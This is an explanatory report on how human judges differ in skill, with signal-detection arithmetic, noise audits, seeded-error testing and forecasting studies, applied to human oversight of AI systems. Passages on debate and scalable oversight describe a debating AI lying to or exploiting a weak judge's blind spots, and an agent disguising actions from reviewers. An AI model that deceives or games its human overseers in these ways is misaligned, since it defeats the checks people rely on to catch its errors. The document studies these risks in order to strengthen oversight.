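# Differences in skill among human judges and what they mean for AI oversight

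## What makes one judge better than another, and why does it matter for overseeing AI?

Human oversight of AI means having people watch what an AI system produces or does and step in when something is wrong. It depends on someone reading an answer, a block of code, a marked-up scan or a log of actions and deciding whether it is acceptable. A judge here is anyone who makes that decision, whether their job title is rater, reviewer, moderator, radiologist or auditor. Judges who look at the same cases often disagree, and some find more of the real faults than others do. Psychologists, doctors and forecasting researchers have studied these differences for decades, mostly in work unrelated to AI.

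### Where human verdicts enter

Developers use many human judgments to train AI systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two outputs and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict their picks, and the developer then trains the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points to two more uses of this kind of label. Safety classifiers such as Llama Guard learn from content that people have labeled safe or unsafe, and evaluation benchmarks measure a model's performance against human ratings, which they treat as the right answers.

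Other verdicts concern a system already in use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides the oversight of such systems into layers. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient does real-time oversight. A developer who notices the system's performance drifting over many cases and retrains it does systemic oversight. A compliance officer enforces rules and contracts. For AI agents that act on their own, the UK AI Security Institute expects automated filters to do the first screening. Its research agenda, *Cognitive Science*, assumes that a human will still have to confirm any costly response to a filter's alarm, and calls for trials of how well human auditors do this.

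Article 14 of the EU's AI Act legally requires human oversight of high-risk systems. But the EU's data protection supervisor has warned that simply adding a human to a decision process does not ensure better outcomes (EDPS, 2025). Much depends on who that person is and what they can detect.

### Two error rates

Scoring a judge requires ground truth, which is the correct verdict on a case, known independently of that judge. Sometimes events reveal it, as when a forecast event happens or a program crashes. Sometimes an organisation creates it by planting known errors among real work. For much AI output, nobody has ground truth. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) discusses research tasks of this kind, where "human approval does not indicate correctness".

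Where ground truth exists, two numbers describe a judge's record. The catch rate is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the judge wrongly flags. Either number alone is easy to game, since a judge can get a perfect catch rate by flagging everything or avoid false alarms by flagging nothing. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), which covers the design of tests for people who work with AI, notes that a test that scores only caught errors rewards candidates for being suspicious. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors and penalizing candidates who "correct" them.

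### Signal detection theory

If one reviewer catches more errors than another but also raises more false alarms, those two rates alone don't show whether that reviewer is better or just quicker to object. Signal detection theory, which David Green and John Swets set out in a 1966 textbook, gives a way to tell.

The theory treats each case as producing some amount of suspicion in the judge. Faulty cases produce more of it on average than sound ones, but the two groups overlap: some errors look innocent and some correct answers look odd. In the standard version both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The judge flags a case when suspicion passes a certain point, the threshold. Moving the threshold down raises the catch rate and the false-alarm rate together. Only a greater distance between the two curves lets a judge catch more errors at the same false-alarm rate. That distance, in standard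 deviations, is d-prime, a measure of discrimination:

d-prime = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. The threshold, c, is minus one half of the sum of the same two z-values. When c is zero, the flagging point is midway between the curves, and a positive c means the judge needs more evidence than that before flagging.

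Take three reviewers, and suppose that each checks 1,000 AI outputs, of which 50 contain an error.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime | Threshold c | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 40 | 95 |
| B | 80% | 40% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 40 | 380 |
| C | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 | 30 | about 29 |

A and C are equally good at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, but C waits for stronger evidence before objecting. B is less skilled and matches A's catch rate only by flagging four in ten of the sound outputs. A manager who looked only at caught errors would wrongly rank A and B level and put C last. Accuracy is also a misleading measure of skill. C gives the correct verdict on about 95% of the outputs and A on 89.5%, but a reviewer who approved all 1,000 without reading them would also score 95%.

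A is more useful than C if a missed error does more than roughly seven times the harm of a false alarm, because A finds ten more errors and raises about 66 more false alarms. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) derives the best threshold from how common errors are, how well the judge discriminates, and what each kind of outcome is worth. With errors in 5% of outputs, A's threshold is ideal when a miss does about twelve times as much harm as a false alarm, and C's when it does about three times as much. An organisation that knows how harmful each kind of mistake is can ask C to flag more readily, but changing how readily B flags would not make B perform like A.

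Another common measure of discrimination is the area under the ROC curve, which plots catch rate against false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that the judge finds a randomly chosen faulty case more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. That chance is about 93% for A and C, about 78% for B, and 50% for someone who guesses.

The conclusion that A and C are equally skilled assumes that the curves have equal width. A single pair of rates can't test this assumption; judges would have to report how suspicious they are. The formula can also fail with small samples, because a reviewer who catches all five planted errors has a catch rate of 100%, for which the formula returns infinity. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends adding one half to the number of hits and one to the number of planted errors, which turns five out of five into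 92%. It also recommends estimating d-prime over several test items.

### Overseers as error detectors

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied this theory to AI oversight. They argue that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors, including both inaccurate and unfair outputs. An overseer can fail because of low sensitivity (their word for discrimination), which means being unable to tell bad outputs from good ones, or because of response bias, the tendency to report an error given a certain amount of perceived evidence. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect either one. The argument is conceptual, but it means that an organisation should check which of the two is responsible when oversight fails, because training in the subject matter will do little for an overseer who already notices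 errors but hesitates to report them.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) shows that a judge's threshold can shift without a significant change in discrimination. In the experiment, 290 people saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI recommendation that was right 70% of the time, with or without further aids, and a last group got tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Recommendations had no significant overall effect on d-prime, but they lowered the threshold, c, by between 0.19 and 0.34 from a baseline of 1.16, so people said the theme was present on weaker evidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so comparing scores alone would have missed this change. People with more task knowledge discriminated better, but their knowledge did not predict where they set the threshold. The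 participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and they were looking for a theme rather than faults in the AI's advice, so the result cannot be applied directly to professional reviewers. It does suggest that choosing knowledgeable judges will not by itself fix a badly placed threshold.

A low d-prime is also not always the judge's fault. Gaube and colleagues, who also treat monitoring as signal detection, say that an overseer can spot a problem only if the relevant information is available and the overseer notices it and interprets it correctly. A reviewer who sees only an agent's final report cannot catch a fault that appears only in the agent's log. A measured d-prime therefore depends on the cases and the available information as well as the judge, so comparisons between judges are fair only when the cases and information match.

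Regulators have to decide whether to measure any of this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts checklists with empirical tests. A checklist might ask whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to overtrust AI, or whether there is a stop button. An empirical test would have overseers work with the system and record whether they detect erroneous outputs and override them when they should. Such tests are expensive, and their results may hold only in the setting where they were run. A checklist is cheap, but an organisation could satisfy every item on it while employing three reviewers like B.

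### Skill, threshold and values

Two judges may disagree about a case because they differ in skill, threshold or values. Suppose an AI system advises a tenant to withhold rent and cites a statute that does not exist. One reviewer passes the answer because she lacks the skill to see that anything is wrong with the citation. Another finds the citation odd but passes it too, because his threshold is high and he flags only when he is nearly sure. Now suppose the citation is real and the advice correct. A third reviewer flags the answer anyway because she believes AI systems should never give legal advice. She read the answer correctly and has an ordinary threshold, but her values give her a different view of what counts as a fault.

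Differences in skill, thresholds and values need different remedies. Training, better information or a different judge can address a gap in skill. Clear instructions about the severity of each kind of mistake can bring thresholds into line. When values conflict, someone has to decide which standard to apply, and until then there is no ground truth for measuring either judge's catch rate. Langer and colleagues encounter this problem with unfairness, which an overseer can detect only relative to a chosen standard of fairness.

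In real data, the causes of disagreement are hard to separate. Jafari and colleagues had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 AI answers to mental-health questions on a shared rubric. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters agree and near 0 when their ratings have little in common, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the rating scales, below the usual minimum of 0.40 for acceptable agreement. The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. Some also rated consistently higher than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Different thresholds could explain these gaps as well as different values could. The interviews support the explanation based on values, because each psychiatrist described a coherent clinical philosophy. One put safety first, another the patient's engagement, and another cultural context. Three raters are few, but the finding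 is enough to show that low agreement among experts does not prove that some of them are bad at the job.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Psychologists also have a term for disagreement that can be used without knowing the right answer. In their 2021 book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the title word for what Sibony's website calls "variability in judgments that should be identical". One of the book's examples, cited in a review at Econlib, is a 1977 survey in which 47 courtroom judges read the same burglary case and recommended sentences ranging from 30 days to five years in prison.

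*How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, summarises the book's three types of noise. Level noise is a difference in judges' averages, as when some judges give harsher sentences overall than others. Pattern noise is a difference in how judges respond to particular cases. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments, as when a radiologist reads the same mammogram differently on different days.

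Level, pattern and occasion noise can combine, as in this example. Reviewers P and Q rate the risk of three AI answers, one each on medicine, law and coding, on a scale from 0 to 10. P gives 6, 7 and 5, an average of 6. Q gives 3, 2 and 4, an average of 3. The three-point gap between the averages is level noise. If that were the only difference between the reviewers, Q's ratings would be 3, 4 and 2. Q instead rates the legal answer two points lower and the coding answer two points higher, which is pattern noise. A month later, P rates the same legal answer 5 instead of 7, which is occasion noise.

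Level noise corresponds roughly to differences in judges' thresholds, expressed on a rating scale. Occasion noise reduces skill, because a judge whose suspicion of the same case changes from one occasion to the next cannot cleanly separate faulty cases from sound ones. Pattern noise may or may not reflect a difference in skill, since Q may know more about law than P does or may just care less about legal risk.

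Occasion noise appears in the data used to train AI systems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes cases in which a model failed by merely repeating the user's input. The same annotator rated the response 1 on one occasion and 47 or 91 on another, most likely because the annotator had not read it carefully one of the times. Other swings seem to depend on which consideration the annotator had most in mind that day. Developers usually check a reward model against preferences held back from training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that this check will miss the distortion if the same raters produced those preferences in the same state. The size of the effect in practice is unknown.

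In Behavioral Scientist's interview *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman said that noise is a property of many judgements taken together and cannot be identified in a single one. He recommended that organisations whose staff do interchangeable work start with a noise audit. Such an audit is attractive for AI oversight because it needs no answer key. However, it cannot show which judges are right, since a panel whose members all miss the same error shows no noise.

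### Superjudges and the debate conjecture

The idea that an AI system's safety might depend on picking the right human judges goes back at least to Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They were concerned with systems that know more than the people who train them, and their main example was a training method called debate. Two AI systems argue for competing answers to a question, and a human judge reads the exchange and declares a winner. Each system learns only to win, in the hope that the most convincing argument will be the true one.

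Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier, whose effect depends on the judge's ability. Strong judges can follow arguments they could never have produced, check them for consistency and against known facts, and drop a prejudice once a debater exposes it. A debater who lies to such a judge runs out of replies. A weak judge accepts whatever supports an existing belief, so a debater's best strategy is to reinforce that belief. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate helps when the judge is above some minimum level of ability and misleads when the judge is below it. (This threshold is unrelated to a judge's readiness to flag.) If they are right, a modest difference in skill between two judges could decide whether debate yields truth or persuasive falsehood.

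They acknowledged that the model is "only intuition". The zone between success and failure could be very wide, or the minimum could vary so much from question to question that even strong judges would often fall short. They also did not know whether most people are above or below that minimum. Six years later, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still named experiments with human judges as a key need. Researchers have since run some. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. These figures are averages over judges, so they don't show how the gain varies with ability.

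Irving and Askell's hope for better judges came from research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project had found amateurs, called "superforecasters", who for years predicted world events better than their peers and many professionals. Their skill could be traced to particular habits of thought, and it improved with practice. Irving and Askell proposed a similar search for "superjudges", whose verdicts would be good enough to train an AI system on. Researchers might find such people, train them or assemble them into teams.

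Whether such people exist depends on several questions that Irving and Askell left to experiment. The first is whether anyone can tell good judges from bad ones. Researchers might screen judges by comparing their verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time, or recognised experts, though an expert in a subject is not necessarily good at judging arguments about it. The second is whether the ability carries over from one domain to another. Irving and Askell thought that skill in weighing arguments might transfer where factual expertise does not, but they had no evidence for this. The third is whether practice, peer review, or formal training such as argument mapping can make people better judges.

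Their own trials show how easily such a test can mislead. In an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and picked the lying debater, and the honest debater never noticed the confusion. In a second debate, on a different question, judges could interrupt to ask questions, and all of them identified the honest debater. These trials are anecdotal, but a researcher who had scored judges on the first debate alone would have blamed them for a flaw in the set-up.

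Judging a debate also poses a problem that forecasting does not, because a debater in training adapts to its judge, either by helping or by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. A blind spot that causes a reviewer to make one error in fifty on a fixed test could become what the system learns to target. Irving returned to this problem in 2025. His *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* separates random noise in human answers, which repeated questioning can average out, from systematic error, which requires a separate kind of robustness.

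Finally, a superjudge would be most valuable on questions to which nobody has the answer, but nobody can compute a catch rate for those. Irving and Askell suggested starting with questions where the experimenters know the truth and the judge does not. A good record on such questions counts in favour of a judge on open questions only to the extent that judging skill transfers, so the proposal depends most on the answer to their question about domains.

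## How can a skilled judge be told from a lucky one?

To find superjudges, Irving and Askell would start by testing many people on cases with known answers and keeping those who score best. But someone will score best on any such test, even if everyone taking it is equally skilled. An organisation that selects judges by their record therefore has to work out how much of that record is luck.

### How far chance alone spreads the scores

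Suppose a company employs 200 reviewers to check AI outputs. It gives each of them 40 seeded errors, meaning known errors planted among the real work. Suppose also that all 200 have the same true catch rate of 60%, meaning that over many thousands of errors each would flag 60%. On 40 errors a reviewer will catch 24 on average, but some will catch more and others fewer. The standard deviation of a catch rate p measured on n errors is

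sampling error = √(p × (1 − p) / n) = √(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.077

or about 7.7 percentage points. The highest of 200 draws from a bell curve lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the best reviewer will score about 81% and the worst about 39%. Any particular reviewer has only a 0.6% chance of catching 32 or more of the 40. If the company had singled out one reviewer beforehand, such a score would be good evidence of skill. Among 200 reviewers, about one will reach it by luck.

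The formula assumes that each reviewer gets a fresh random draw of errors. If all the reviewers face the same 40 errors and some are easier than others, chance spreads the scores a little less than the formula predicts. If one team gets harder errors than another, the scores will differ for a reason unrelated to the reviewers, and no correction for sampling error will remove that difference.

### Reliability and shrinkage

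Now let the reviewers really differ. Their true catch rates still average 60% but have a standard deviation of 10 points, so about two thirds of them lie between 50% and 70%. The scores now vary because of both skill and luck, and the two variances (squared standard deviations) add up. The variance of the true rates is 0.10², or 0.01. The luck part changes slightly because p is no longer the same for everyone: the average of p × (1 − p) is 0.24 minus 0.01, which is 0.23, and dividing by 40 gives 0.00575. Reliability is the share of the total variance that comes from true differences:

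reliability = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.00575) = 0.63

The company would not know the true spread in skill in advance but could estimate it. The scores of the 200 reviewers would have a standard deviation of about 12.5 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 7.6, and 12.5² − 7.6² is roughly 10², so the estimated standard deviation in skill is about 10 points. If the subtraction left nothing, the company would have no evidence that its reviewers differ in skill.

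Take a reviewer who caught 36 of the 40 errors, or 90%. Someone with that score is more likely to be a good reviewer who was lucky than a superb one who was not, because there are more good reviewers than superb ones. Shrinkage allows for this by keeping only the reliable part of the reviewer's lead over the average:

estimated true rate = 60% + 0.63 × (90% − 60%) = 79%

Even that is uncertain, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 68% to 88%.

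The company can use the same arithmetic to decide how many errors to seed. Dividing 0.23 by 0.01 gives 23, and the reliability of a test with n errors is n / (n + 23). Shrinking a reviewer's score is equivalent to adding 23 imaginary errors to their record and assuming that they caught 60% of them.

| Errors per reviewer | Reliability | Estimated true rate after a score of 90% | Ordinary cases needed if 1% contain an error |
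|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 69% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 74% | 2,000 |
| 40 | 0.63 | 79% | 4,000 |
| 92 | 0.80 | 84% | 9,200 |
| 207 | 0.90 | 87% | 20,700 |

Reaching a reliability of 0.8 takes about 92 errors per reviewer. If the company seeded no errors and relied on a natural rate of 1%, each reviewer would have to check about 9,200 cases, which would take 184 working days at 50 cases a day. Someone would also have to establish the correct answer for every case. False-alarm rates are much easier to measure, because 99 of every 100 ordinary cases contain no error.

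These figures depend heavily on how much the reviewers differ. If the true spread is 5 points instead of 10, the 23 in the formula becomes 95, and a reliability of 0.8 requires 380 errors per reviewer. Ranking reviewers who are more alike takes more data and benefits the company less.

### Checking whether a lead lasts

The company can also test for lasting skill directly by checking whether the same people do well twice. In a split-half test, it scores each reviewer separately on the odd-numbered and even-numbered errors, then correlates the two sets of scores. The correlation will be near zero if all reviewers are equally skilled, and about 0.47 if the true spread is 10 points. That is the reliability of a test with 20 errors. The Spearman-Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r), converts this figure into the reliability of the full test, and gives 0.63 again.

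A good week can look like skill in a split-half test, because a reviewer who was well rested when the errors came up will do better on both halves. Correlating one year's scores with the next year's avoids this, and researchers who study forecasters use the same check. If skill is stable and the company seeds 40 new errors each year, the correlation should again be about 0.63. A much lower figure would suggest that the reviewers have changed or that the errors have, perhaps because a new AI model makes different mistakes. It could also mean that the company has dismissed its low scorers, since correlations fall when the remaining reviewers are more alike.

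Regression to the mean follows from the same numbers. On average, the reviewer who scored 90% will score about 79% on the next 40 errors without having become worse, and reviewers who scored 40% will rise to about 47%. A company that sends its lowest scorers on a course will see them improve by about seven points even if the course is useless. To find out whether the course works, the company needs a comparison group of equally low scorers who did not attend.

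### The dispute over lie-detection "wizards"

Research on lie detection shows what can happen when people select the best scorers from a very large pool. The psychologists Paul Ekman and Maureen O'Sullivan spent years looking for people who were exceptionally good at spotting liars. Science News' *Deception Detection* describes one of their tests, in which about 500 Secret Service agents, polygraph examiners and courtroom judges watched ten one-minute clips. In each clip, a nurse described a pleasant nature film she was supposedly watching, but half of the nurses were actually watching gruesome medical films. In other tests, people lied or told the truth about their opinions, or about whether they had stolen $50.

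Average scores on these tests are close to the 50% that guessing would produce. *Is Le Mot Juste?* (O'Sullivan, 2013) counted as experts those who scored at least 80% on two or more of three tests. January Payne's 2004 article *Test of Truth* put the number of these "wizards" at 31 out of more than 13,000 people tested. By the time of O'Sullivan's chapter, there were 50.

If each test has ten clips, a guesser has a 5.5% chance of getting eight or more right, and a 0.86% chance of doing so on at least two of three tests. If 13,000 guessers took all three tests, about 112 would qualify as wizards. Ekman and O'Sullivan found fewer, but the comparison is unfair because Payne describes volunteers who watched "up to three" sets of videos. The number expected from luck depends on how many people went on to the later tests and what score they needed to get there. In *Wizards of Lie Detection*, Ekman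 recalls that only about 5% of those tested "did better than chance". If he means they got at least eight of ten clips right, guessing would account for all of them.

Bond and Uysal (2007) argued in *On Lie Detection "Wizards"* that chance could explain the wizards' scores and that the testing procedure fell short of normal standards for psychological measurement. O'Sullivan replied in the same journal with *Unicorns or Tiger Woods*, saying that they had criticised an early account of an ongoing research programme and misdescribed how she selected her experts.

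Two of O'Sullivan's later findings are hard to attribute to luck alone. She reports that no college student has ever met the criterion, although researchers have tested thousands. If 2,000 students had guessed on all three tests, about 17 should have qualified. This is strong evidence if students went through the same sequence of tests as everyone else, but weak if few of them got past the first. She also found that wizards' mistakes depended on their profession. Her 18 police experts averaged 88% on lies about a crime but 69% on lies about emotions, while her ten therapists averaged 61% and 82%. Luck alone would not explain why police officers and therapists failed on different tests. However, the groups are small, and a mixture of skill and luck would explain the results equally well. Some police officers may be moderately good at spotting lies about theft, with luck lifting a few of them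 above 80%.

In 2008 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo published a meta-analysis of whether people in general differ in their ability to detect lies. It covered 247 samples, with a total of 12,704 judges according to *It's the deceiver, not the receiver* (Law, Jackson and colleagues, 2018). Bond and DePaulo estimated that, after correction for measurement error, the standard deviation of this ability was less than one percentage point. Reliability was correspondingly low. According to Law and colleagues, it was 0.13 by one estimate and 0.22 by another, based on the Spearman-Brown formula, whereas researchers normally want about 0.70.

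The same judges differed much more consistently in credulity, or how often they believed people, with reliabilities of 0.43 and 0.75 on the same two measures. In signal detection terms, they had different thresholds for believing someone but were nearly equal in discrimination, the ability to tell lies from truths. The correlation between a judge's accuracy on lies and on truths was −0.09. If some judges were generally better than others, this correlation should have been clearly positive, because a skilled judge would do well on both.

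O'Sullivan objected that most people in this research were college students with little experience of lies that matter, and that the liars they watched had little at stake, so there may have been nothing to detect. Law and colleagues then ran two more studies. In one, 123 Australian students judged German speakers they could not understand, so they had to rely on voice and appearance. In the other, 117 native German speakers took a similar test. Neither study found meaningful differences in ability, but the two did not settle O'Sullivan's objection, because the first again used students and neither tested the professionals among whom she had found her experts.

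Low reliability in a general sample also does not rule out a handful of exceptional people. Suppose that one person in 400 judges 85% of speakers correctly and everyone else 54%. The standard deviation of true ability would be only about 1.5 percentage points, and it would be even lower among students if O'Sullivan is right that they include no wizards. To find out whether a high scorer is exceptional, researchers need to test that person again on new material.

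*Deception Detection Expertise* (Gary Bond, 2008) tested high scorers a second time to see whether they were skilled or lucky. Bond (not Charles Bond, who criticised the wizards) showed videotaped statements by paroled felons to 112 law enforcement officers and 122 students, and picked out two people who scored over 80%. When he tested them again, they scored 90%, discriminating well and showing no bias towards calling people liars or truth-tellers. If luck had produced their first scores, regression to the mean should have lowered their second ones, so the retest is better evidence of skill than any number of high scores on a first test. But it concerns only two people, both correctional officers, who may know felons unusually well.

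By contrast, the psychologist Aldert Vrij gave 35 police officers four tests and told Science News that in the early results "none was consistently good or consistently bad". Ekman, who still believes in the wizards, wrote at the age of 90 that the research remains unfinished. Overall, the evidence suggests that most people differ very little in how well they detect strangers' lies. A few may have real skill, at least with liars of a familiar type, but most of the tests used to find them were too short to identify anyone with confidence.

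### When the outcome depends on the verdict

Lie-detection researchers knew who was lying, but in ordinary work, whether anyone learns the right answer often depends on what the judge decided. *The Selective Labels Problem* gives the example of bail. If a court releases a defendant, it can see whether that person later fails to appear, but if it keeps the defendant in jail, nobody learns whether they would have appeared. Researchers who study how courts override an algorithm's bail recommendations face the same problem.

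AI oversight has this problem wherever a reviewer can block an output or an action. Users may complain about a fault in an approved output and so expose it, but they never see a blocked one. In the earlier example, reviewers A, B and C each checked 1,000 outputs containing 50 errors, and B was the least skilled and flagged far too much. If every error they approved later came to light, errors would make up 1.2% of the outputs that A approved, 1.7% of B's and 2.1% of C's. B would look better than C on this record because B blocked so many outputs that few errors got through.

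The record becomes even less reliable if a manager sends the hardest work to the best reviewer. If one in ten of the outputs A reviewed had contained an error, A would have missed 20 of 100 errors, and errors would make up 2.4% of A's approvals, so the most useful reviewer would appear to be the worst.

Assigning outputs at random solves much of this, because each reviewer then gets about the same number of errors, of about the same difficulty. The company can then count missed errors per 1,000 outputs assigned, instead of per output approved. By this measure, A and B each miss 10 and C misses 20, which correctly shows that C catches fewer errors.

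To turn these counts into catch rates, the company needs to estimate the total number of errors. It can have experts examine a random sample of all outputs, including blocked ones, or let a random sample of low-risk outputs through without review. If 5% of the sample is faulty, each pile of 1,000 contained about 50 errors. Reviewer A missed 10, so A caught about 40, or 80%. A flagged 135 outputs, so about 95 were false alarms. The company can calculate all this without settling whether any particular blocked output was faulty. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the sample and on errors in approved outputs eventually surfacing, because a subtle error that no user notices is counted as caught.

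Differences in leniency can partly replace such a sample. A lenient reviewer lets through cases that a strict one would have blocked, so some of the missing outcomes can be observed. But this doesn't help with cases that every reviewer blocks. For these, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the experts' shared verdict as if it were the observed outcome when there is reason to think that their agreement comes from expertise. This may be a sensible way to train a predictive model, but it is riskier as a way to score judges, because if all but one of them share a mistake, the one who is right will be marked wrong.

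### Seeded errors and threat image projection

Seeding avoids selective labels because the organisation knows the right verdict whatever the judge decides. Airports routinely do this with a system called threat image projection, which inserts an image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. After the screener flags or clears the bag, a message tells them that the object was artificial and they caught it, or that they missed it. The airport gets a catch rate for each screener, and the screener gets practice with objects that almost never appear in real bags.

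The 200 reviewers could work under a similar scheme. If one case in every 50 contained a seeded error, a reviewer who handled 50 cases a day would see 92 seeded errors in 4,600 cases, or 92 working days. With one in 20, it would take 37 days. The company would have to remove each seeded error after the reviewer's verdict so that missed ones did not reach customers.

Heavier seeding, however, would raise the share of errors in what a reviewer sees from 1% to about 6%, and people look harder for things they expect to find. In a 2005 visual-search experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 30% of targets when 1% of the images contained one, but 7% when half of them did. A catch rate measured during a month of heavy seeding will therefore overstate the rate in the months that follow. Permanent seeding would keep reviewers alert to real errors too, but would probably also raise their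 false-alarm rate.

Judges may also learn to recognise seeded items. An airport's library of threat images is finite, and an inserted image can look slightly wrong against the bag around it. If a reviewer with a true catch rate of 60% recognises one in five seeded errors as a plant and always flags it, the measured rate rises to 68%. High reliability doesn't rule this out, because if some reviewers are consistently better than others at spotting plants, their scores will agree from one half of the test to the other even though the test is measuring that skill instead of the ability to catch real errors.

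The deeper problem is that people can seed only the errors they know how to make. A company's staff can invent a citation or put a bug into working code, but they may not be able to imitate a mistake that a capable AI system makes in a long argument, or an action that an agent has disguised. A reviewer who excels at finding invented citations could be average at finding these mistakes and disguised actions.

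The company can check for this by comparing reviewers' seeded scores with the real errors they let through, if it assigned the real cases at random. It should expect only a modest correlation, because a reviewer who checks 1,000 ordinary cases meets only about ten real errors, which gives a reliability of 0.30. The highest correlation to expect between two imperfect measures is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. The seeded scores have a reliability of 0.63, so the limit here is √(0.63 × 0.30), or about 0.44. A correlation near 0.4 across the 200 reviewers would be good evidence that catching seeded and real errors takes the same skill, and one near zero would mean that the company had been selecting reviewers for the wrong thing.

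## How much do forecasters differ, and does the difference last?

Forecasters are easier to score than reviewers. Nobody has to seed errors, because the right answer usually becomes known whatever the forecaster said. Irving and Askell also took their model for superjudges from forecasting. The early evidence of forecasting skill was discouraging. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking which came true. In 2005 he reported that specialists had barely outdone "dart-throwing chimps" (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). The main evidence that skill lasts comes from a tournament that began in 2011.

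### The Brier score

A forecast is a probability, so a catch rate cannot measure it. Tournaments commonly use the Brier score, which takes the gap between the forecast and what happened, squares it, and adds up the squares for every possible outcome. A forecaster who calls an event 90% likely scores:

- (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02 if it happens
- (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62 if it does not

Lower Brier scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Exaggerating confidence worsens the average score. Someone who rightly believes that an event is 70% likely will score 0.42 on average by saying 70%, and 0.50 by saying 90%. Unlike d-prime, the Brier score combines two abilities, telling likely events from unlikely ones and giving them accurate probabilities.

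### The Good Judgment Project

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament on the sort of question intelligence analysts are asked to answer. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions, according to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016). Five university-based teams competed. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led one, the Good Judgment Project, which did so well that IARPA stopped funding the other four after the second year, according to Luckbox's *The Superforecasters*.

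In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the project's first two years. It started with 2,246 volunteers and scored them on 85 questions in the first year and 114 in the second. One question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. Forecasters could revise their answers until a question closed. They also chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared scores within each question to stop anyone from gaining by picking easy ones.

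In the project's first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to 12 conditions. These differed in whether people received about 45 minutes of training and in whether they worked alone, saw others' forecasts, discussed questions in teams or traded in a prediction market. The researchers then took the five best performers from each condition, about the top 2%, and called these 60 people superforecasters. For the second year, they placed the superforecasters in five elite teams of 12.

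These are average Brier scores from that second year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

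The gap is large. On yes-or-no questions, someone who was always 73% sure and right 73% of the time would score 0.39, while someone who was always 89% sure and right 89% of the time would score 0.19. Superforecasters were about as accurate in a question's first week as untrained people working alone were in its last, when much more was known. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the best superforecaster that year, Doug Lorch, scored 0.14, while giving even odds to every outcome would have scored 0.53.

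### Too little regression to the mean

The 60 had the best scores among about 2,000 forecasters, so regression to the mean should have worsened their scores in the second year. Mellers and colleagues found no sign of this. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions*, a 2015 article on the same project, reports that superforecasters showed no regression to the mean two years in a row. However, AI Impacts mentions some regression among individuals, with roughly 70% of superforecasters keeping their status from one year to the next. If the rankings had been pure luck, about 2% would have kept it.

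Luck therefore can't plausibly explain the whole lead. But the share who kept their status, 70%, is suspiciously high even for a stable skill. In the last section's example, reviewers' scores on 40 seeded errors would correlate at 0.63 from one year to the next. If scores follow a bell curve, only about a quarter of the top 2% would be in the top 2% again a year later. Keeping 70% of them there would require a correlation of about 0.95, which is higher than almost any psychological test achieves. Unless the rule for keeping the status was looser than a fresh top-2% cut, something must have improved these people's performance after they were selected.

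### How much was selection?

The obvious explanation is the way the project treated the forecasters it put on elite teams. It gave them able teammates and a flattering title. The project paid all forecasters who answered enough questions the same amount, regardless of accuracy, so money was not a factor, but leaderboards offered recognition. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), a study of individual differences in the same tournament, found that people who deliberated longer and updated more often were more accurate, and joining an elite team gives a person good reason to do both.

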